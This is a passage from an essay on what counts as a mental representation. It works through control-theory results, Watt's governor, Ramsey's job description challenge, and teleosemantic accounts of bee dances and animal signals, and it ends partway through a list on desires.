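Some theorists have tried to settle the matter mathematically. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes a system's state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy $H(Z)$. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) formulates the theorem as saying that any regulator that is maximally simple among the optimal ones must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator.

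To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, always aiming for the more common one would make outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in a given state.

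The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the more damaging criticism that the theorem establishes only that the regulator follows a deterministic rule, which could prescribe the same action in every state. If leaving the heating on low always gives the most predictable room temperature, a heater stuck on low counts as a "model" of the weather under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to the complete state of the system whenever it acts. No feature is absent, so direct tracking is enough, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an internal stand-in.

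Control theorists have a related result called the internal model principle. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one standard version, which concerns an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" that someone wants to keep on target, and a controller that acts on the plant:

1. The environment runs by itself, unaffected by the controller, and the controller can observe the full state of the plant.
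2. Regulation works. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once the system is on target, the controller runs "open loop", so that its changes no longer depend on input from the plant.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under the first three assumptions, the controller's behaviour on target is a simplified copy of the whole system's behaviour. Adding the fourth makes it a simplified copy of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find this fourth assumption hard to motivate.

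A small example shows why the principle comes close to requiring a stand-in. Suppose a disturbance pushes a platform by +1, 0, −1 and 0 in a repeating cycle. To keep the platform exactly still, a controller must push by −1, 0, +1 and 0 in step with the disturbance. But if it succeeds, its sensors give the same reading at every step. The controller can't use that reading to tell which push comes next, so it needs at least four internal states that follow one another in the right order. These states let it counter a disturbance it can no longer detect, much as the super-sunflower turns in step with a hidden sun.

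The example relies on an exact target. If the platform may wobble a little, the controller can wait for a wobble and push back, so it needs no internal cycle. Baltieri and colleagues note that a controller that corrects errors in a noisy world must keep reacting to its input, which breaks the third assumption. They also connect that assumption with what cognitive scientists call "detachability", a state's capacity to operate without input from what it concerns. So the principle shows what a detached controller must be like to succeed, but it assumes that the controller is detached. Baltieri and colleagues also use "model" to mean a mapping that a theorist draws between two systems, rather than a mechanism inside one of them.

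### Belief states

The theory of partly observed decision problems deals with hidden features. The world is in some state $s$, and the agent takes an action $a$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $\Omega(o \mid s')$. In one of Cifuentes's examples, the agent moves along a row of five places with a sensor that usually identifies the place but sometimes returns only "fail".

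The agent's belief state $b$ assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Omega(o \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts the world's new state, the factor in front of it adjusts that prediction for the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A standard result is that an agent can act optimally on its current belief state alone, however long its history, because that state already includes everything in the past that matters for future success.

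Suppose the T-maze has three lights along the corridor, and each independently indicates the rewarded arm 80 per cent of the time. If all three indicate left, the probability that the reward is on the left is $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or about 98 per cent. If two indicate left and one indicates right, the probability is 80 per cent. The best robot turns left in both cases.

An agent that kept such a belief state internally would have an excellent stand-in for the hidden feature. But the result shows only that a belief state is enough, so a successful agent may lack one. At the junction, the robot needs only one bit recording which arm is more likely, and doesn't need to distinguish 98 per cent from 80. When two histories call for different actions at places that look the same, optimal behaviour does require the histories to leave some difference, either in the agent or, as with the robot that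 hugs the wall, in its surroundings.

### World models recovered from behaviour

Brooks asked whether an agent could become generally capable without learning a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that, within their framework, it could not. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state at every step and follows a deterministic policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

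The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a certain lever opens a door three times in ten, and that an observer who doesn't know this wants to find it out from the agent's behaviour. The observer sets the following goal: either press button A and then have the door open at most $k$ times in the next ten pulls, or press button B and then have it open more than $k$ times. With $k=2$, the chance of at most two openings is about 38 per cent, so the best agent presses B. With $k=3$, the chance of at most three is about 65 per cent, so it presses A. The switch at three tells the observer that the door opens about three times in ten. By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can recover the probabilities $P$ that govern the whole environment. The error of each estimate $\hat P$ is at most

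$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.10 when $n$ is 50 and 0.03 when $n$ is 500. An agent that can reach more distant goals must therefore encode a more accurate model in its policy. In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, and an observer can recover nothing from its policy. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

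This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the model has to match how the environment really works. But it doesn't show that the agent has a stand-in for an absent feature, because the agent sees the whole state at every step and never has to make up for a missing signal. The observer also recovers a different kind of fact from the one the T-maze robot needs. The door's three-in-ten chance of opening is fixed, whereas the rewarded arm changes from trial to trial, so a stand-in for it would have to change too. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

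In principle, the policy could be a huge table with an entry for every goal and history. An observer could extract the probabilities from the table even though no part of it would be devoted to the lever. Nobody could build such a table for a wide range of goals, which is a good reason to expect something more compact inside a real agent, but the proof does not rely on this. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what they contain.

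Cifuentes extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The agent in the proof can still succeed without tracking hidden features. It makes one informed choice at the start, between button A and button B, and can then achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. It can do this even if every state looks the same to it, and it can reach its goal without detecting that it has done so. Its policy encodes how the environment works, but it keeps no record of where it is. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent to which every state looks the same can then do as well as possible without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

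### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues set out to repair the good regulator theorem for agents that can't see everything. Their agent has an internal state $x$ that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading, and its environment has a state $y$. Both are deterministic. An observer chooses which combinations of $x$ and $y$ count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of good combinations that the agent and its environment, once in it, never leave. The observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief about the environment:

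$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

On this interpretation, an agent in state $x$ believes that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, and that the agent always believes its goal to be satisfied. They also prove the converse, so a system is a good regulator if and only if it can be interpreted this way.

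The theorem needs very few assumptions, so it covers almost anything. A doorstop has only one internal state. If it holds the door open, an observer may credit it with an unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions in $R$. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects one by one, with internal states that change with the evidence. They don't yet have an exact measure of how far a system is from the doorstop. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the set $R$.

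The T-maze shows that this reveals little about what is inside an agent. For a robot that sets an internal switch at the light, $R$ pairs "switch left" with "reward left", so the observer can say that the robot believes the reward is on the left. The robot that follows the wall has no switch, and its internal state is just its latest sensor reading. But in every successful run, "wall sensed on the left" also occurs with "reward left". The observer can therefore credit both robots with the same belief about the reward, although only the robot with the switch has kept anything inside it since passing the light.

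## What separates a representation from any other internal cause of behaviour?

Many things inside a system affect what it does without being about anything. A full fuel tank makes a car accelerate more slowly, but few people would say that the tank represents the petrol's weight. Philosophers who ask what counts as a representation often discuss the centrifugal governor that James Watt designed for steam engines in the eighteenth century.

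### The Watt governor

An engine that drives a room of sewing machines speeds up when workers stop using some of them and slows down when they start again. The governor keeps its speed nearly constant. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, describes how it works:

1. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle.
2. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards.
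3. As the arms rise, they move a linkage that partly closes the throttle valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down. The balls then drop, the valve opens and the engine picks up speed again.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that this device was a better model for cognition than the digital computer, and that it worked without representations. It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder thought this added nothing to the explanation, because two equations already account for everything the governor does. One describes how the engine's speed changes with the angle of the arms, which sets the valve. The other gives the acceleration of the arms:

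$$\ddot\theta = (n\omega)^2\sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is friction. The terms are, in order, the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag on the moving arms, and neither equation uses the concept of representation.

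Van Gelder also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled, when $\cos\theta = g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 50 turns to 60, the arms are still near 44 degrees at first. As they rise, they change the speed they supposedly represent. Van Gelder concluded that "representation" was too simple a concept for two quantities that continuously determine each other.

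Bechtel accepts the equations but asks why Watt put the arms there. The valve cannot respond directly to the engine's speed, so Watt needed a part that would vary with the speed and could also move a linkage, and the arms do both. On this account, the angle of the arms is a vehicle and the engine's speed is its content. The flywheel and spindle are the producer, the part of a system that generates a representation, and the valve mechanism is the consumer, the part that acts on it. Bechtel holds that any control system needs states like this, whether or not natural selection or a designer put them there. He had already argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that theorists like van Gelder were wrong to think their models did without stand-ins.

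The delay is no problem for Bechtel, since a representation can be out of date. The governor can also go wrong in a way that looks like misrepresentation. If the belt to the spindle slips, the arms drop while the engine is running fast, the valve opens and the engine runs even faster. Bechtel can say that the arms misrepresent the engine as slow, but van Gelder can explain the runaway engine just as well by saying that the belt slipped and the arms fell.

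Under Haugeland's absence condition, the governor tracks the engine's speed directly, because a signal from the engine moves the arms at every moment. Bechtel has to reply that the speed is absent for the valve, even though it is present for the governor as a whole. But any link in a causal chain interacts directly only with its neighbours, so this reasoning alone would make the flywheel a representation of the piston for the spindle. Bechtel's account avoids this result because it is restricted to controllers.

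*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) also redescribes the governor in richer terms, using active inference, a theory on which a system acts to make its own predictions come true. If one device fits all these descriptions, we cannot settle whether it represents anything by showing that a description fits.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey notes that anyone can describe a rock as acting on the belief that it should sit very still. He therefore asks theorists to say what job an internal state does that makes it a representation, rather than just describe it as one. He calls this the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in a cell is a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says that it absorbs a chemical and does nothing else. The structure may be real and important, but nothing in the biologist's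 description makes it a pump.

The challenge is to explain what makes an internal state a representation, which a theory of content can leave unexplained. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because a traveller reads it. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. Nobody inside a brain reads its states as a traveller reads a compass. A theory that leaves the reading unexplained implicitly assumes a small mind that does it, while a theory that replaces the reading with mere cause and effect may no longer describe anything that resembles representation. Ramsey thinks Ruth Millikan's theory has the first problem and Fred Dretske's has the second.

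Dretske held that a state represents a feature if evolution or learning has recruited it to control behaviour because it responds to that feature. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving dots and help trigger a tongue strike. On Dretske's account, natural selection gave the cells this role because the dots were usually insects, so the cells represent insects.

Ramsey objects that a system can make use of something's reliable responses without using it as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, recounts Ramsey's example of someone who plants a tree where it will give shade at a particular time of day. The planter relies on the way the shadow depends on the sun, but wants to keep cool, not to learn where the sun is. The same person could use the shadow as a sundial, and only then would it represent anything. *Representation Re-construed*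 lists Ramsey's other counterexamples to the idea that detectors are representations: a gun's firing pin, which responds reliably to the trigger, and rusting iron, which responds reliably to water and oxygen. Morgan adds the infrared sensor in an automatic tap, which does the same job as the handle on an ordinary one.

A lot depends on this for Ramsey, who thinks that neural network models and much of neuroscience explain behaviour with detectors alone. If detectors don't represent, these theories are not representational, whatever their authors call them. (Ramsey exempts internal states that work like maps, though Morgan denies that these differ in kind from detectors.)

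Morgan replies that Ramsey has shown only that responding reliably and being useful are not enough to make something a representation. A detector could still be a representation because of some other property. Fruit flies, for example, have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid heat. These neurons keep the fly cool, as a shade tree does for the person who planted it, but the fly may also get information from them about where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather forecast to stay dry still learns about the rain.

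Morgan also thinks the tree fails Dretske's own test, which requires the state to guide behaviour whose success depends on the thing indicated. The planter sitting in the shade isn't trying to do anything about the sun's position. This is a good reply to the tree example, but it doesn't help with the tap, where the sensor turns the water on because hands are there and the water is wasted if they aren't.

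Ramsey admits that the final test is a judgement about whether a state's role looks representational in the ordinary sense. Some such test is reasonable, since a doctor who called viruses "representations" would not have a representational theory of disease. But people's judgements vary, and *Representation Re-construed* suggests that they depend on how willing we are to see a system as an organism with goals and behaviour. This is easy with a frog, very hard with a gun, and somewhere in between with Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans in an MIT laboratory. This is a plausible account of why scientists talk about representations in frogs and not in firing pins. It is less satisfying as an answer to Ramsey, because it explains more about how people describe the frog than about what the frog's cells do.

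### Four proposed marks

A better answer would be based on something in the system itself. We can test four proposals on the governor and four other cases. These include a thermostat, whose metal strip switches off the heating; the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards some chemicals and away from others; and the ant's home vector.

The last is a plant that has something in common with the super-sunflower. Almost all organisms have a circadian clock, a chemical cycle of roughly 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Morgan describes how the clock in *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns the leaves overnight to face where the sun is about to rise. It can keep doing this for several days without sunlight. In *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists often study, the clock helps build up chemical defences against insects overnight, even if there has been no light.

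| Proposed mark | Governor | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Ant | Plant clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by a consumer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operation without current input | No | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Flexibility | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constancy | No | No | No | Disputed | No |

Requiring a consumer excludes mere side effects. The thump of a heart carries information about how fast the heart is pumping, but no part of the body has to act on the noise. All five cases meet this requirement, since each has a further part that responds to the state. But many other cases meet it too. Millikan accepted that a flow of adrenaline, which prepares the body for exertion, represents a situation that calls for exertion.

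A consumer also has to use the state to deal with whatever the state is supposed to be about. Morgan mentions a Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years and has a "clock" with a 47-hour cycle. The clock still regulates the fish's metabolism, so it has consumers, but it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that it helps the fish deal with.

Applied to a mechanism, Haugeland's absence condition requires it to keep working without current input. The governor and the thermostat fail this condition because they stop tracking as soon as the signal stops. The ant meets it, as does the mallow in the dark, whose clock could drift out of step with the sun just as the super-sunflower's mechanism could.

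*E. coli* is a harder case because it retains a trace of something it can no longer detect, but uses this trace only together with a current signal. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. A larger problem is that this mark would exclude most ordinary perception, since a person who reaches for a cup in plain view gets signals from the cup throughout.

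A criterion based on flexible behaviour could count perceptual states as representations. In *Correspondence and Construction*, Dupre sets three conditions for attributing a representation to an organism. The organism must behave differently in different circumstances, differences in its sensory input must not be enough to explain this, and differences in distal features must explain it. Distal features are features of objects in the world, which the organism detects through proximal signals such as light on the retina. The second condition typically holds when the same input leads to different behaviour or different inputs lead to the same behaviour. The third excludes systems that behave at random, which could meet the first two.

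Dupre says that *E. coli* fails because its movements depend strictly on the chemicals reaching its receptors over a short period. Plants that bend towards light fail for a similar reason. The governor fails the third condition. It may seem to meet the second, because its arms can be at different angles for the same engine speed, depending on whether they are rising or falling. But this difference is only a delay, and no distal feature makes it appropriate.

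The ant meets the second condition. On the same featureless ground and under the same sky, two ants run in different directions because their nests lie in different directions. The mallow also meets it, although Dupre doesn't discuss the plant. Its input is darkness both at midnight and just before dawn, yet it holds its leaves differently at the two times, and the position of the coming sunrise explains why. The light it received several days ago could also explain its behaviour without any mention of the sun's present position, just as the ant's earlier steps and glimpses of the sky could explain its run. The second condition therefore works only if "input" means recent input, which requires a cutoff for how recent. The few seconds over which *E. coli* compares concentrations count as recent, but a night or a foraging trip does not.

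For Burge, the mark of representation is perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of the same distal property while the proximal stimulation changes. A patch on the retina leaves an object's size and distance open, so the visual system needs other clues. In Dupre's example of a tiled floor, tiles further away project smaller and less distinct images, and the visual system treats this gradual change as a sign that the surface stretches into the distance. An upright board painted with large, sharp tiles at the bottom and small, blurred ones at the top could project the same image, which is why paintings can give an illusion of depth. Burge calls the rules that lead from stimulation to perception "formation principles". Because perception depends on these rules, it can be wrong about the object even when the eye has registered the light correctly.

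This criterion counts the reach for the cup as representation and excludes the governor, the thermostat and the bacterium. It also excludes the mallow in the dark, because the clock has no changing stimulation from which to recover a constant property. Burge goes further and denies that smell or the sense of temperature represents anything. The ant's vector comes out the same whether it walks 3 m east and then 4 m north or 4 m north and then 3 m east, which looks a little like constancy. Dupre counts insect navigation among the clearest cases of representation, but Burge denies that path integration is perceptual representation.

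### Burge's objection and three replies

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge also objected to functional theories in general, because if a representation is just a state with the function of carrying information or guiding behaviour, representations turn up almost everywhere in biology. Other critics had said the same about Millikan's theory. As Morgan notes, Colin Allen and Marc Hauser complained that some interactions between trees would have content, and Kim Sterelny complained that saliva would represent food. Burge thinks biologists can explain what a bacterium does by saying that it responds to certain stimuli and benefits from doing so, and that calling its internal states accurate or inaccurate explains nothing further. Benefit also doesn't require accuracy, since an animal that flees from every rustle may survive very well while being wrong most of the time.

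One reply is to accept the result, as *Liberal Representationalism* (Marc Artiga, 2016) does in defending theories that attribute representations to very simple organisms. Saying that bacteria represent their surroundings may sound odd, but odd consequences are common in science, and the simplest members of a category often look unlike the familiar ones. The reply needs cases in which talk of representation helps explain something. *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it cannot digest, because they fit the same receptors as nutrients. A liberal can say that the bacterium misrepresents its surroundings as containing food. Burge can answer that the fit between chemical and receptor explains the swimming, and the history of selection explains why bacteria have such a receptor. Accepting bacterial representations is consistent, but it doesn't by itself meet Ramsey's demand for an account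 of the representation's job.

Peter Schulte instead adds Burge's mark of representation, constancy, to a teleosemantic theory. In a 2015 article on perceptual representations, he argues that functions can fix what a perceptual state represents, while constancy mechanisms separate the states that represent from those that only respond. This deals with bacteria and saliva. But simple devices can have a little constancy too. Suppose sunlight warms a thermostat's case, and a second sensor lets the thermostat subtract the effect, so that it gives the same reading for the same room temperature even though its first sensor is warmer. The second sensor improves the thermostat, but it would be strange if it had also turned a mere cause into a representation. Schulte could ask for more elaborate constancies, but the boundary would then be a matter of degree.

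Against this reply, Patrick Butlin argues in *Representation and the Active Consumer* (2020) that even a simple sensor can produce representations if the system that consumes them is capable of independent action. For example, the human sense of temperature may lack the constancies of vision, but someone who feels cold can put on a coat, shut a window or decide to put up with it. The governor's valve and the thermostat's switch have no such alternatives. The ant has more options than they do, since it can use a stored vector to run home or to return to the feeder. Butlin's requirement probably excludes the mallow, whose leaf can do little in response to the clock's signal except turn.

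I find it hard to see how to make "independent" precise without asking too little or too much.

 

If it is enough for the consumer's response to depend on other things too, a boiler that responds to its thermostat only at certain hours qualifies. But a consumer that must have its own goals and choose how to pursue them begins to resemble the small mind Ramsey warned against.

### Information, usability and use

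Some of these disagreements arise because researchers use one word for several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four questions about an internal state. Does it carry information about some feature? Is the information useful for the system's goals? Is it in a format the system could use? And does the system use it?

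Cells can carry information in a format that is hard for later cells to use. Suppose that food is on the left when exactly one of two cells is firing, and on the right when both or neither are. If all four patterns are equally likely, the pair carries one full bit of information about the food's location. But a later cell that adds the two signals, with any weights, and fires above some threshold can get at most three of the four patterns right. An extra stage of processing could make a single cell fire when the food is on the left. This would add no information, but it would make the existing information much easier to use. Baker and colleagues give the retina as a real example. Its signals contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout can recover it.

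The review sorts research into three levels according to which of the questions matter:

- At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information. This is common in computer science, where people say that a layer of a neural network represents its input because its activity depends on the input.
- At the second, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. Neuroscientists often work at this level when they train a simple decoder to read, say, the category of an object from recorded brain activity.
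- At the third, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. Many philosophers require this, as do neuroscientists who intervene on the brain. Stimulating an area called MT, for example, biases a monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving.

The choice of level affects what counts as an error. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object, yet the visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as before, so there is no error at the first level. Rewiring the super-sunflower likewise left its mutual information unchanged. The third level has its own drawbacks. It excludes a foreign phrase that someone has memorised but cannot yet use. It also doesn't settle what a representation's content is. Although biologists have known for decades that the frog uses its cells to catch prey, philosophers still argue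 about whether the cells represent food or small moving things.

Baker and colleagues also asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference which level they worked at. The answers varied widely. Some people thought about representations at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected, but this pattern is consistent with higher-level claims being harder to test. A recording can show that brain activity carries information, but researchers usually have to intervene to show that the brain uses it.

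Baker and colleagues hold that the levels suit different research projects, and that there is therefore much less point in asking which kind of state is *really* a representation. This resolves the disagreement between a computer scientist who says that a network's layer represents edges and a philosopher who denies it only because nobody has shown that the network uses them, but it leaves open the dispute over the governor. The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the engine's speed, that information is useful for keeping the speed constant, the linkage can respond to it, and the valve moves as a result. Van Gelder and Bechtel could agree on all four points and still disagree about whether calling the angle a representation explains anything that the equations leave out.

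## Can what a state is used for fix what it represents?

The desert ant's home vector might represent where the nest is, how far the ant has walked, or where the ant should run next. Watching the ant use the vector doesn't tell us which, because the ant would run the same way in each case. In 1984 Ruth Millikan proposed looking at what such uses had achieved in the past and what the world had to be like for them to achieve it. Her theory, often called biosemantics, prompted much of philosophers' interest in teleosemantics.

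### What a honeybee's dance means

One of Millikan's favourite examples is the waggle dance. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the dark hive and dances on the upright comb. Other bees follow the dance, then fly out to look for the nectar. The important part is a straight run during which the bee waggles its body. The angle between this run and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar, and the run lasts longer when the nectar is further away. For simplicity, suppose that each second of waggling corresponds to one kilometre.

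On the theory as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, we can work out what a dance means in four steps:

1. Identify the producer and the consumer. The forager produces the dance, and the bees that follow it are the consumers. (Inside a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.) Selection or learning must have shaped the two to cooperate.
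2. Identify the consumer's function. Bees still follow dances because following them brought earlier bees to nectar.
3. Look at the occasions when this worked, and ask how. A bee followed a two-second run angled 40 degrees to the right of vertical, flew 2 km in a direction 40 degrees to the right of the sun, and found nectar because there was nectar there. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way of performing the function. The capital N marks a technical sense: it concerns what explained the successes, however rare they were.
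4. Find the rule that relates dances to the world on all those occasions.

For a run of $t$ seconds at an angle $\alpha$ to the right of vertical, the rule is

$$(t,\ \alpha)\ \mapsto\ \text{nectar } t \text{ km away, at } \alpha \text{ to the right of the sun}$$

A bee's dance performed today means whatever the rule assigns to it. If a farmer has mown the flowers since the forager left them, the dance is false, even though the bee danced as it should have.

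The rule also covers dances that no bee has ever performed. Adding half a second to the run corresponds to adding half a kilometre to the distance, so a new combination of length and angle also corresponds to a location. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) compares Millikan's treatment of such cases with the case of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown its species has never produced before. Selection kept the camouflage system because it matched the skin to the background, so the new shade has the derived function of matching the branch the chameleon is on. A new dance likewise gets its function from the system that generates dances, and it can fail to perform that function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that a mechanism working in poor conditions may produce things that cannot do what they are for. For example, a forager may misjudge its flight and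 dance for 1.5 km when the nectar is 2 km away.

A forager bee's dance depends on the bee's measurement of its own flight as well as on the nectar. Millikan argues that the dance is not about the measurement, because the hive gained no food when bees followed an accurate record of a flight to a field without nectar.

The same steps give a content for the ant's home vector. The consumers are the mechanisms that steer the ant and start its search. Ants still have them because they got earlier ants home, which they did when the vector matched the distance and direction of the nest. A displaced ant's vector correctly records its outward walk but doesn't get it home, so on Millikan's theory the vector is about the nest and is false. She can also accept that the vector is a command to run a certain distance, because she allows for states that both describe and direct, which she calls "pushmi-pullyu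 representations".

### Why a signal can mean danger when it is usually false

A beaver that notices a threat slaps its tail on the water, and beavers nearby dive for cover. Even this simple signal belongs to a set, because a splash at one time and place corresponds to danger at that time and place. Suppose that beavers are nervous and only one splash in ten is a response to real danger. Suppose also that escaping is worth 100 units of fitness and that each dive costs 5 in lost feeding time and energy. The average gain from diving is

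$$0.1 \times 100 - 5 = 5$$

Diving benefits beavers overall as long as more than one splash in twenty is a genuine alarm. If ten splashes in a hundred are genuine, beavers that always dive gain 1,000 units and lose 500. The whole gain comes from those ten, while the other ninety dives account for 450 of the units lost. So the genuine alarms explain why beavers still respond to splashes, and they differ from the other splashes in that there was danger. On a theory that a signal means its most common cause, the splash would mean a falling branch or a gust of wind.

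Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. That call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. Likewise, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most die without doing so.

This answers one of Burge's complaints about functional theories, that an animal can flourish while being wrong most of the time. The beaver does that, and the theory still gives its signal a definite content. The arithmetic does not address Burge's other complaint, that calling a simple creature's states inaccurate explains nothing further.

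False representations that lead to success are harder to deal with. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens on a pool halfway there. Papineau replies that the monkey's drive to drink has achieved its end, but its belief that the stream has water has not performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect is lucky if its camouflage makes a child laugh and the laughter scares off a bird, but the camouflage has not performed its function of hiding the insect.

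If a belief regularly helps people by being false, luck can't explain the benefit. Suppose that most people overrate their own social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. Papineau's answer is that such a belief has two functions. One is to boost confidence, which it does even though it is false. The other is to guide people towards whatever they currently want, and here a false belief can let them down. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 will be disappointed if the belief is false. Papineau takes the second function to fix the content because all beliefs have it, whereas only a few also have the function of boosting confidence. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but a theorist still sometimes has to decide which of a state's useful effects fixes its content.

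### How much of the past goes into the content?

Besides nectar, the bees' past successes depended on enough oxygen in the air and roughly normal gravity. Critics have asked whether Millikan's theory makes every dance mean that there is nectar over there *and* plenty of oxygen. Several of her interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal belong in its content. A condition is specific if the consumer needs it when the signal occurs but neither needs it nor normally has it when the signal is absent. Bees need oxygen whether or not anyone is dancing, so on this view oxygen is not part of the dance's content.

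This reply does not answer a second objection. Richard Hall and Karen Neander pointed out that food does an animal no good if the food is infected or a predator is standing beside it. The successes that explain why a frog snaps at prey all involved uninfected food with no crow nearby. Unlike oxygen, uninfected food is not always around, so it counts as specific to the signal. The frog's signal then seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", plus a further condition for each other thing that could have gone wrong.

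Millikan replies that a state could have such detailed content only if its producer had the function of making states that match such detailed conditions. For that, the producer's senses would have to pick up something that carried information about infection and crows, and they do not.

Suppose that a bee's dance raises the chance of nectar at a certain spot from 10 per cent to 90, and that 95 per cent of nectar is free of disease wherever it is. The dance then raises the chance of disease-free nectar from 9.5 per cent to 85.5, so in the ordinary statistical sense it carries plenty of information about disease-free nectar. But once we know that there is nectar, the dance carries no further information about disease, since the chance that the nectar is disease-free is 95 per cent with or without a dance. Millikan's reply works if it concerns this further information.

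Read that way, the reply may exclude too much. The forager's senses respond to properties such as sweetness and scent. Once we know that a liquid has those properties, the dance gives no further information about whether it will nourish the colony. By the same test, the dance would be about sweet, scented liquid and not about food. Millikan wants the content to include nourishment but not infection, so she needs a difference between them that the appeal to information doesn't obviously supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether the reply departs from her original theory, which many readers took to base content on the consumer alone, though Millikan rejects that reading. Withrington raises the related objection that, for animal signals, contents based on benefit don't match the ones that ethologists attribute on independent evidence about what animals can recognise.

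Another question is which benefit in a chain of benefits fixes a state's content. Bees that follow dances reach nectar, which feeds the colony, which helps it to reproduce. Each of these effects explains why bees follow dances, so why does the dance mean "nectar" and not "something that will help us reproduce"? Papineau borrows Neander's answer that the specific function of a part is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where the part first appears as a unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it still performs that function if the lungs have failed and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, the mechanism that follows dances has performed its function if the bees reach the nectar, even if the honey later spoils.

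### From desires to beliefs

A dance has one main use, but a person can use a belief for almost anything. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge might drink it, throw it out or offer it to a guest. No single result explains why people have that belief. Papineau's original theory, which he developed alongside Millikan's in the 1980s, deals with this by starting from desires:

1. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, or favoured the ability to form desires of that type. The selection may have happened over generations or through reward during an individual's life. The desire for water is for getting water into the body, and it has done its work even if a faulty stomach then wastes the water.
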